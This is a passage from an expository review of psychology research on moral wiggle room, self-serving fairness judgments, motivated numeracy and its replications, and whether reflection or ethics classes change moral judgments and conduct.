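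People may have left the payments hidden because they couldn't be bothered to click, or because leaving a button alone felt more innocent than choosing ignorance. Larson and Capra (2009) tested this in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Choosers had to open one of two folders, either to reveal the stranger's payments or to keep them hidden, and both took the same effort. They took their pay in cash from envelopes, so even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. The share who chose B fell from 78% in the open version to 22% when interests conflicted in the hidden one, and 53% chose not to look.

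Each group had only nine people, so those percentages represent seven people and two people. Chance seems to have affected the original results as well. Among choosers who didn't look, none chose B when interests conflicted, but a third did when interests agreed. They couldn't have known which situation they were in, so only luck can explain the difference.

Much more evidence now supports the basic finding, though with a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty percent of participants avoided information about how their actions would affect someone else. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they received it automatically, compared with a drop of 37 points in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment.

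The two averages also give a rough estimate of how many people acted differently because they avoided the information. Suppose everyone who avoided it acted selfishly, and everyone else behaved as they would have anyway. Then about four in ten avoiders would have been generous if someone had told them the consequences. The others would have been selfish regardless, so ignorance at most made them more comfortable. All of these experiments took place online or in laboratories in the United States or Western Europe, according to Medical Xpress (2023), so the results may not apply to people elsewhere.

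### Fair settlements in a mock lawsuit

People can also favor themselves when they choose what counts as fair. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. Participants said how much the second person should get. The same hourly rate would come to $35.71. Participants who were told they had worked ten hours asked for an average of $35.24, while those who were told they had worked seven said the other person should get an average of $30.29. There are arguments both for paying by the hour and for keeping the two payments closer together, and participants leaned toward whichever principle favored them.

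*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues, uses a mock lawsuit to show how this kind of bias affects negotiation. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each participant guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would consider fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. Each five minutes without agreement cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees. If they didn't reach an agreement, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

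When participants knew their side before reading the case, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it only after reading the case and making their estimates. Both groups knew their sides when they bargained, so they had the same reasons to bargain hard. The economist David Autor (2006) explains the reasoning behind the design in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*: it should be easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

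Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles first, and the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was so much smaller than in the original that a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful, which seems generous, although the effect was in the same direction.

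*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a similar bias outside the laboratory, in how Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards judged fairness. Autor notes that these negotiators may have answered the researchers strategically, and that something else may have caused both their disagreements and their strikes.

Reasoning can reduce this bias when people use it to look for weaknesses in their own case. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues gave the lawsuit to 98 business students and asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others.

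The instructions also warned students that disputants are often surprised by how unfavorable the judge's ruling is, which might have directly lowered their expectations. But in earlier work, telling people about the bias hadn't helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. Listing weaknesses may be an unusually effective remedy, since Landeo's (2014) review, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, concludes that the bias generally survives both experience and attempts to correct it.

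### Hidden motives in medicine, education and charity

Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue in their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain* that self-serving motives shape whole institutions. They accept that people see doctors to get well, go to school to learn and give to charity to help. But they claim that people also have less admirable motives, which they prefer not to notice, and that these explain features of each institution that its official purpose does not.

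They suggest that people buy medical treatment for one another partly to show that they care, much as someone might bring soup to a sick friend who has plenty to eat. Their evidence includes a large experiment from the 1970s in which the research organization RAND randomly assigned American families to insurance plans. People with free care used considerably more care, but by most measures they ended up no healthier than people who had to pay part of the cost.

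The last year of a degree raises pay far more than the years before it, although students presumably don't learn far more in that year. Simler and Hanson infer that students are largely trying to prove to employers that they are clever and diligent. Donors to charity seldom give anonymously or find out how much good their gifts do, which suggests to Simler and Hanson that donors want others to see them as generous.

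This evidence is weaker than the experiments because many motives could produce the same behavior. Batson knew how often a fair coin would favor the student who flipped it, but nobody knows how much medicine people would buy if they cared only about health. They might buy too much because they are frightened or overestimate what doctors can do. The RAND experiment randomized the price of treatment, so it provides good evidence that the extra treatment did little, but it doesn't show why people wanted it. To test their motives, researchers would have to vary whether anyone else would know about the treatment, just as Dana, Weber and Kuang varied whether choosers automatically saw the stranger's payments.

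Showing that people have a motive does not show that they hide it, either. Many students say openly that they are in college to get a better job. Simler and Hanson also selected puzzles that their thesis seemed able to explain, a problem that Yong and colleagues admitted in their own work on rationalization.

Still, motives may be easier to hide in institutions than in a laboratory. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. A family that insists on another futile operation for a dying grandfather will rarely meet anyone who questions their motive. If Simler and Hanson are right, such shared beliefs would help explain why these motives go unnoticed. They would also make the thesis harder to test, because there would be few unbiased people to compare against.

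### Self-deception or managing appearances

People who act selfishly while appearing fair may believe they are being fair, or they may know they aren't and care mainly about how they look. Batson favored the first explanation, self-deception. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he summarized his experiments as showing little evidence that people want to be moral but considerable evidence that they want to appear moral, to themselves as well as to others.

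But some results suggest that people know they are being selfish. In one of the four studies in *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?*, people were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide how much money each person got only if they could fudge the result. People who had convinced themselves that they were fair should have accepted a coin they couldn't fudge. In two of the studies, hypocrisy also correlated with valuing conformity, which the researchers take as a sign of wanting to look moral to others.

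A 2006 experiment by Dana and two other colleagues also suggests that other people's opinions matter. They gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger who hadn't yet heard about the arrangement, then offered the participants $9 to leave. If they left, the stranger would get nothing and never hear about it. A substantial minority took the $9. Someone who only wanted money could have kept all $10, and someone who wanted the stranger to have a dollar could have given it to him. Leaving makes more sense for a person who wants to keep the money without disappointing anyone.

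The results of Batson's mirror experiment and Larson and Capra's envelope experiment are harder to explain as attempts to impress others. The mirror added no observer except the student herself. In Larson and Capra's experiment, nobody could identify a selfish chooser, yet far fewer choosers were fair when they had an excuse. The choosers may still have cared what an anonymous stranger thought of them. A stranger who received $1 in the open version knew that somebody had deliberately left him with it, while in the hidden version the chooser might not have known what the stranger would receive.

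In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) criticize Dana, Weber and Kuang's account for not distinguishing between several explanations. An excuse could reduce the damage people expect to their image, make selfishness seem more socially acceptable, or spare them guilt. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues want researchers to measure these effects separately, because the behavior alone is compatible with all three.

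There is better evidence that people believe their own claims when the truth is harder to establish than the result of a coin flip. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) had participants act as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. The agents gave a public valuation, then a private one that only the experimenter would see. As in the Munich experiments on overconfidence, the researchers paid for accurate private answers, in this case $3 for a valuation within $3 million of an expert panel's. The private valuations were also biased toward the agent's side, and Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed them.

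Babcock's bargainers probably believed their predictions too. Their optimism could cost them the accuracy bonus, and pairs who disagreed most about the award were the least likely to settle, which left both sides paying legal fees. But a sincere belief isn't necessarily a motivated one. Like Zhang and Rand's persuaders, the agents may have changed their views just by focusing on one side's arguments.

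Paying people for accuracy does sometimes remove the bias. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* describes an experiment by Shaul Shalvi and colleagues in which people misread ambiguous information in their own favor, but not when accuracy determined their pay. Apparently they could see the facts correctly when they had a reason to. Moore's agents may have been unable to do the same because a company's value can't be observed directly.

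People who refuse to learn the stranger's payments don't fit either description neatly. They have no false belief about the payments, so on Mele's account they haven't deceived themselves about them. They may still be deceiving themselves about why they refused.

### Why people need an excuse

About three quarters of choosers in the open versions gave up a dollar to help a stranger, even when the experimenters couldn't know who had done so. A person who cared only about money would take the $6 openly, without needing an excuse or bothering to flip a coin he meant to ignore. At least half of the people who would have been fair in Dana, Weber and Kuang's open version seem to have been selfish once they had an excuse, so the lack of one had been restraining them. Kunda argued that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and the same seems to be true of what they do.

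Moral standards can restrain people who don't value fairness for its own sake. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many of the people who chose fairly mainly disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Like the craving for coherence, that dislike gives reasons some influence over conduct, because whether a person takes the extra dollar depends partly on whether she can find a justification for it. If she loses that justification, she may act differently even though her desires haven't changed.

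Some people were fair even when they had an excuse not to be. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's hidden version, 37% of choosers still gave up the dollar when interests conflicted, and most participants in the experiments that Vu and colleagues reviewed didn't avoid the information. In the studies where people could fudge a coin flip, those who valued everyone's welfare were more likely to act with integrity. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues therefore expect the effect of an excuse to depend on how much people care about others and about their own image. Someone who cares about neither will be selfish with or without an excuse, and someone who cares enough about the stranger will look at the information and then help him.

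Reminding people more forcefully of their duty may not be the best way to make them fairer. Linh Vu, who led the review of willful ignorance, suggests that strongly moral language threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to avoid information. Vu recommends making the ethical option the default instead, but adds that researchers still need to test systematically whether milder moral language helps.

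## Whether stronger reasoners show more or less motivated reasoning

A cleverer person might find more excuses for taking more than her share, or she might see through them sooner. Psychologists have tested whether people with greater ability show more motivated reasoning, less, or about the same amount, mostly on political questions, where people often want one side to be right.

### Intelligence and one-sided arguments

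In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins and his colleagues asked people to come up with arguments about an issue. More intelligent people thought of more arguments, but the extra arguments mostly supported their own side.

Later experiments, however, mostly found that more intelligent people are just as one-sided as others. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed these experiments in 2013 and concluded that myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one experiment, Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against proposals such as letting people sell their organs. The students gave more arguments for the side they favored, and the more intelligent students were just as one-sided as the rest.

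Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues gave people descriptions of badly designed experiments. People with greater verbal ability criticized the experiments better, whether or not they liked the findings. But people were harsher on findings they disliked, and greater verbal ability didn't reduce the difference.

Stanovich and West found the same thing without asking for arguments. They told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. They told other students that the Ford Explorer was this dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban, and 51.4% thought Germany should go ahead. The figure was real and came from the Explorer. Students above the median in intelligence favored the American car as much as students below it.

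Most of these participants were university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that several of the correlations were zero, whereas a strong relationship should have been at least partly visible even among students. They also compared students' beliefs on 15 matters where their habits or loyalties might influence them. For example, smokers were less likely than nonsmokers to accept that secondhand smoke is harmful. The bias was not smaller among the more intelligent students on any of the 15.

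Intelligence does help when experimenters tell people to ignore their opinions. For example, the argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health" is logically valid, although its conclusion is false. When the instructions say to assume that the premises are true and judge only the logic, more intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside. The students who wrote about selling organs or judged the cars did not get such an instruction.

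Stanovich and colleagues conclude that intelligence lets people set an opinion aside but doesn't make them notice when they should. This would explain why bias stays the same as ability rises, since abler people may leave much of their ability unused. The explanation doesn't assume that they improve equally at making bad arguments and at catching them. Babcock's business students also needed a prompt. They settled far more of their mock lawsuits when someone asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case.

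### The gun-control table

A much better-known experiment seemed to show that ability makes bias worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked why Americans persistently disagree about facts that scientists can study, such as whether gun laws reduce crime. If they disagree because many people don't understand the evidence, people who are good with numbers should disagree less.

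Kahan and his colleagues expected people who are better with numbers to show more motivated reasoning, a hypothesis called motivated numeracy. Numeracy here means both the ability to use quantitative information and the habit of doing so. One citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on policy, but he could lose friends and even work if his group rejects it. He therefore has a stronger reason to agree with his group than to be right, and being good with numbers makes it easier for him to find support for the group's view.

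The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and the results of one fictional study. For some of them, the study compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. Participants had to say whether cities with the ban were more likely to see crime fall or more likely to see it rise. One version had these numbers, although participants didn't see the last column:

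| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 223 | 75 | 223/298 = 74.8% |
| No ban | 107 | 21 | 107/128 = 83.6% |

The right way to read this table is to compare the share of cities where crime rose, which was smaller among cities with a ban than among those without one. The table is easy to misread because the raw counts make the ban look harmful. Crime rose in about three times as many cities with a ban as it fell in, but it also rose in most cities without a ban. And because the table includes far more cities with a ban, more than twice as many of them had a rise in crime.

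Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the correct answer was that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban, while the tempting shortcuts made the ban look helpful. Two other versions used the same numbers for a skin cream that might cure a rash or make it worse. The arithmetic was therefore equally hard for everyone, but the correct answer suited some people's politics, went against other people's, and had nothing to do with politics in the skin-cream versions.

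Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. More numerate participants did much better on the skin-cream version, which about three quarters of the top tenth of scorers answered correctly. On the gun-ban version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer fit the participant's politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got three numeracy questions right with people who got seven right. When the data supported their side, the higher score raised the chance of a correct answer by 21 percentage points for conservative Republicans and 32 for liberal Democrats. When the data went against their side, it raised the chance by only 3 and 11 points respectively, and neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

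As a result, the more numerate participants were more divided. Among people with low scores, those who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among people with high scores, the difference was 45 points. This 20-point increase is the main evidence for motivated numeracy, but its margin of error was 16 points either way, so the real increase could have been small.

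The researchers think that most people stop at a shortcut if it gives them the answer they want. If it doesn't, they look harder, but only the more numerate can work out what the table shows. On this account, numeracy doesn't make anyone less accurate. In the model's estimates, people with high scores were at least as likely to be right as people with low scores in all four political comparisons. High scorers were more divided because their advantage in accuracy was much larger when they liked the correct answer.

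### Attempts to repeat the result

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four earlier sets of experiments that reproduced the effect, including one by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 people and an Australian one about climate change. Their own study only partly reproduced it. They asked 746 people, most of them British, whether a stricter border policy had reduced radicalization among immigrants. People again used their numerical skills less when the evidence went against their outlook, but the more numerate people weren't more polarized. The researchers could afford fewer than half of the 1,600 participants they had planned, so they could have missed a real difference.

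Researchers also argued over what counts as a fair test. Christina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to reproduce the effect while testing a way to reduce it. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, published a guest post that year questioning whether their experiment was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters suggested that failures like this one might come from small samples of easily recruited people, who may not resemble ordinary Americans.

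Persson and colleagues also failed to replicate the effect in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and sample size can't explain their result because they tested 3,000 people. They publicly committed to a plan of analysis beforehand, which prevents researchers from choosing a method once they know what result it gives. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Persson's team found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias.

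Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) then addressed the complaint about unrepresentative samples in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel that survey researchers use to represent the whole country, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. They kept the original numbers in the table but tested four topics in addition to gun control: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

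The hypothesis is easier to test if we write it as an equation. Let *W* be 1 when the correct answer suits a person's politics and 0 when it does not, and let *N* be the person's numeracy compared with the average. Then

chance of a correct answer = *a* + *bW* + *cN* + *dWN*.

Here *b* is the advantage that a welcome answer gives someone of average numeracy, *c* is how much numeracy helps when the answer is unwelcome, and *d* is how much greater that help is when the answer is welcome. Motivated numeracy predicts that *d* is positive, whereas *d* would be negative if numeracy protected people from bias.

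Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, but numeracy was about as strongly related to accuracy when the answer was unwelcome (0.110) as when it was welcome (0.111). *d* was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero (P = 0.94).

The results on gun control didn't support the original finding either. The less numerate half of the people who saw that topic were 19 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was welcome, compared with only about 2 points for the more numerate half. This is the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues had found, though the difference between the halves could have been chance (P = 0.089). Only the results on taxes resembled theirs, and those weren't statistically significant either.

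By then, Stagnaro and colleagues could cite six failed replications and three with mixed results, against a single success by an independent team, the Australian one. Their list omits two American sets of experiments that Connor and colleagues had counted as successes, so the theory's record is somewhat better than the list suggests. Tappin and Rand had criticized the theory before they tested it, but they published their plan in advance, used the kind of sample its defenders had asked for, and had more than twice as many participants as the original experiment. They still did not find the predicted effect, and their result is much stronger evidence than the early successes.

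### Whether prior beliefs explain the pull

Even if numeracy doesn't strengthen people's tendency to favor welcome answers, that tendency may not come from wanting those answers to be true. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that the usual experiments often can't show that a political motive caused the result. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, also from 2020, they applied this criticism to studies of ability. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true, but they also start with different beliefs, so researchers who compare the two parties can easily mistake the effect of a belief for the effect of a wish.

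Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that a gun ban reduces crime, and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. For simplicity, they agree that it must either reduce crime or increase it, and that a study of the question gets the right answer 70% of the time. Neither of them cares which answer is right. A new study then reports that the ban increases crime. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is right is

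- for Ann, (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%
- for Bob, (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 95%

Ann should think the study is probably wrong, and Bob should be nearly sure it is right. An onlooker might accuse both of believing only what they want to. *Reasoning about climate change* makes the same point about sources of uncertain reliability. Someone can reasonably conclude that a report is unreliable when it contradicts much of what they know about the subject.

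The table experiment seems to avoid this difficulty, because participants judge what the numbers show, not whether the ban works. But prior beliefs can also affect how carefully people check their work. A nurse who reads a patient's temperature as 37°C writes it down, while if she reads 27°C she takes it again. She isn't hoping for a particular number, but she will catch more mistakes in readings that look wrong. Someone who believes that gun bans reduce crime may likewise suspect he has made a mistake when a quick look at the table suggests the opposite, and if he is good with numbers, he will find it.

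This would produce the pattern in the original experiment even if people had no wish to protect a group. *Reasoning about climate change* describes a study that fits this idea. Once researchers took prior beliefs about climate change into account, more reflective people no longer seemed to show more partisan bias. They did give more weight to their prior beliefs when they judged new information.

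Yu and Opfer found something similar with 1,000 Americans. Numeracy didn't increase bias when they sorted participants by politics, but when they sorted them by their prior beliefs about the subject, numeracy helped more if the data agreed with those beliefs. This was true even of the skin cream. The desire to fit in is an unlikely explanation there, because few people would have thought their standing with friends depended on a cream they had never heard of.

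But Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this comparison, and their data were also odd. Participants answered correctly 49.9% of the time, about what guessing would produce, and on two of the four versions the more numerate people did worse than the rest. The idea is worth testing with a better sample.

Prior beliefs probably don't explain the whole effect of politics. When Stagnaro and colleagues took them into account, a match with people's politics still added 8.1 points, down from 9.3, and a match with their prior beliefs added another 6.1. A follower of Tappin could answer that a few survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the effect of beliefs will still look like an effect of politics. A follower of Kahan could answer that the beliefs may themselves be products of motivated reasoning. A man who has avoided one side's newspapers for twenty years can correctly weigh a new study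 against what he knows and still be biased, because what he knows comes from selective reading.

### Motivation to reason and motivated reasoning

Philosophers have raised a different objection, which would apply even if the original finding had held up. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) reconstructs Kahan's account of how numeracy divides people and concludes that the process involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning."

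A numerate liberal who glances at the table may think the gun ban made crime worse. Because she dislikes that conclusion, she calculates the rates and finds that cities with the ban did better. Her politics motivated her to do the arithmetic, but she did it correctly and got the right answer. A numerate conservative who sees the same table may wrongly stop before calculating the rates, but most people make the same mistake when the table is about a skin cream.

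Whether this counts as motivated reasoning depends partly on the definition. If what a person wants to be true determines when she stops checking, it also influences what she concludes, even if each step is valid. She will tend to correct the mistakes that hurt her side and keep the ones that help it. Over many studies, this would leave her with a badly distorted view of the evidence.

But the objection does count against the usual description of the finding as proof that clever people use their intelligence to explain away unwelcome facts. Participants in the table experiment only chose between two answers, and nobody recorded them explaining anything away. Klaczynski's experiments, in which people criticized studies, came closer to measuring that skill, and the more able participants in them weren't more biased.

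### Making the evidence easier to read

If people fall back on their politics because the table is hard to read, an easier table should reduce the bias. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a problem about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Participants solved it once without help and then saw it again with help.

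In the first experiment, the researchers helped participants by giving them a text explaining how to do the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, they put the percentages in the table, and the bias shrank substantially. This fits Kunda's claim that people believe what they want only as far as reason permits, because two percentages are hard to misread. It also fits the view that people fall back on what they already believe when a calculation is too much trouble. The result therefore doesn't show whether the bias came from a wish, but it suggests that much of it depended on how hard the problem was.

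Other aids have worked less well. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment in which making the differences between the numbers larger helped people solve the problem but only slightly weakened the bias. Yu and Opfer drew the data as shaded lines, which raised accuracy from 43% to 56% but helped no more with gun control than with the skin cream. People may need someone to turn the counts into rates for them, which is the crucial step.

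In most of the replications, people numerate enough to work out the rates for themselves were no less biased than others. We might have expected them to be less biased if supplying the rates reduces bias. Perhaps, like Stanovich's students, they could have done the work but saw no need to. Participants had little reason to make the effort, since a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

### Reflection and self-control

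Being good with numbers is different from being inclined to stop and think. Psychologists often measure that inclination with the cognitive reflection test, a set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In a 2013 experiment that he described on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, Kahan found that people who did well on this test were more biased than others when judging evidence about whether liberals or conservatives are more closed-minded. Each side likes to call the other closed-minded.

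*Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026), a British study, provides weak evidence for the opposite. Its 504 participants each judged about ten news messages and favored those that suited their views, on both political and nonpolitical topics. The researchers compared this bias with scores on the cognitive reflection test and with inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response.

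Neither reflection nor inhibitory control seemed to matter much. On political topics, more reflective people were probably somewhat less biased, while the results for inhibitory control were inconclusive. According to an early summary of the research, *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), a negative relationship between reflection and political bias was 20 times more likely than a positive one. This ratio concerns only the direction of the relationship, and researchers can be fairly sure of the direction even when the relationship is too weak to have much practical importance. Borghi and colleagues conclude that the associations they studied are likely small.

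### Accuracy, bias and hostility

Numeracy has clear benefits outside politics. In *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025) retested eleven findings about numeracy with 209 Polish speakers, though motivated numeracy wasn't among them. Six findings replicated with the original measures, including those showing that numerate people understand medical risks better, know more about finance and more often choose the option with the highest expected value. Two more replicated only when people rated their own numeracy.

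Being better with numbers also didn't significantly protect people from the framing effect, in which they choose differently when the same facts are worded as gains or as losses. But the experiment had only 209 participants, so it could easily have missed some protection.

In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure accuracy and bias separately in the same person. They gave Germans true and false statements about climate change and migration. For half of the statements, the correct response suited the political left, as with the true statement that the Arctic had about a third more summer ice in 1980 than today. For the rest, it suited the right, as with the false statement that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year.

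Stolp and colleagues measured political bias in 1,359 people by comparing how well each person did on statements that suit the left and statements that suit the right. Bias is the difference between the two scores, however many mistakes the person makes overall, so someone who gets most of the answers right still has a left-wing bias if he does much better on the statements that suit the left. This bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, so it can't be just a lack of either. People who were biased about climate change also tended to be biased about migration. Education and knowledge aren't the same as reasoning ability, but the result agrees with what Stanovich found for intelligence and what Stagnaro found for numeracy.

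This research suggests that people with greater ability usually get more answers right but are about as biased as everyone else toward answers they like. The largest and most careful tests have mostly gone against the claim that ability increases this bias. There is also little evidence that ability reduces it, except when people are told to set their opinions aside. All of the evidence about ability is correlational. Researchers can randomly choose who sees a welcome answer but not who is numerate, and numerate people may differ from others in schooling or in how closely they follow politics.

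Researchers still draw different lessons for education. Kahan and colleagues value science teaching but don't expect it to end political disputes over facts. They would rather keep beliefs about those facts from becoming signs of group loyalty. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023) recommends concentrating on basic science literacy and critical thinking instead. If ability improves accuracy without affecting bias, both views are partly right, because better teaching would help people on each side get more facts right but wouldn't necessarily make them fairer to the other side's evidence.

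Cognitive ability may even increase political hostility. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, 2024) used two national surveys with 9,035 Americans. Participants took a ten-word vocabulary test and rated how warmly they felt toward more than 20 groups, such as feminists and Christian fundamentalists. Vocabulary is a rough but common stand-in for general cognitive ability.

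Liberals with larger vocabularies distinguished more sharply between groups on their own side and groups on the other. In the 2012 survey, the gap between how much liberals disliked the most liberal and the most conservative groups was about 38 points on a 100-point scale for those with high vocabulary scores, and about 12 points for those with low scores. Conservatives with high scores also drew a somewhat sharper distinction in 2012, but not in 2016. In a further study of 3,498 people, planned before the researchers had access to the data, scores on the cognitive reflection test were unrelated to hostility.

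These results may reflect greater political knowledge rather than greater partisanship among cleverer people. Cassario and colleagues suggest that abler people know more about politics and so can better tell which groups oppose what they believe in. A liberal who doesn't know what Christian fundamentalists stand for has no political reason to dislike them. If she learns that they want to ban something she values, she may come to dislike them without reasoning badly.

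## Evidence that reflection changes moral judgments and conduct

A good argument may change the minds of able reasoners even if they are as biased as everyone else. To test whether reflection changes moral judgments or conduct, researchers have to give people something to reflect on and then see what they think or do.

### Time to think about an argument

In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene used Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, siblings who sleep together and come to no harm, to test whether reflection changes moral judgments. The 142 participants, from Harvard's pool of research volunteers, read the story along with an argument that the couple had done nothing wrong. Some read a weak argument, that making love adds to the love in the world. Others read a stronger one, that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it tends to produce unhealthy children, so the disgust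 is no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. Half the participants answered immediately, and the other half had to wait two minutes.

The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one among people who had the two minutes, but not among those who answered immediately. Both arguments had the same conclusion, so people who only wanted to please the researchers had no reason to respond to one more than the other. But this interaction between argument strength and time accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers asked for opinions just once, within minutes of the argument.

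Sýkora, Herec and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, repeated the experiment with 347 Czech and Slovak students, which gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large as the original. The students rated acceptability on a seven-point scale. Those who read the strong argument gave ratings 0.14 points higher than those who read the weak one when they had time to think, and 0.15 points higher when they didn't. Both differences could easily be due to chance. A second replication, with 717 students, found that the strong argument had a very small effect, which was again no larger among people with time to think. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which reports both replications, concludes that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the sample or the setting.

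Sýkora and colleagues suggest that their students may have been less liberal than Harvard's. More than a third of them gave the couple the lowest possible rating, so any argument had to change firm opinions. Still, both replications planned their analysis in advance and used much larger samples, so they deserve more weight than the original. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a later attempt that also failed to replicate another experiment in the 2012 paper. In that experiment, people who took the cognitive reflection test before reading moral dilemmas were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

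Extra time may do little to change moral judgments unless people have something new to think about. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* reports a study of about 1,500 people that found no significant difference in moral judgments or stated values between those made to answer quickly and those made to wait. Asking people to think about their reasons may have more effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which this made people more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences.

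Stanley et al. (2019) also found that reasons can affect judgments of taboo acts. When they drew people's attention to harm that such acts could have caused but didn't, people condemned the acts more severely. The dumbfounding interviews had left open whether thoughts about harm influence the judgment or merely follow from it, and this result shows that they can influence it. But most people already disapproved of the acts, and it's presumably easier to strengthen a condemnation than to talk someone out of it.

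### A class on the ethics of eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reviewed the evidence and found very little. Two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of student donations suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect on conduct, but these were too few to settle the question.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran what they believe was the first controlled test of whether ordinary philosophy teaching changes conduct outside the classroom. Singer, who is well known for his arguments against eating animals, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after studying the ethics of eating meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

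Researchers divided 1,332 students in four large classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that people's enjoyment of meat can't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. These students discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other group did the same with an article and a film about giving to charity. The researchers later obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The students didn't know that anyone would examine their receipts, so they had no reason to choose food to impress the researchers.

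Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterward, the figure was 45% for students who had studied meat and still 52% for those who had studied charity. The researchers found no sign that the effect faded over the several weeks of records they had. Many students seem to have bought somewhat less meat, but only one clearly switched to vegetarian food.

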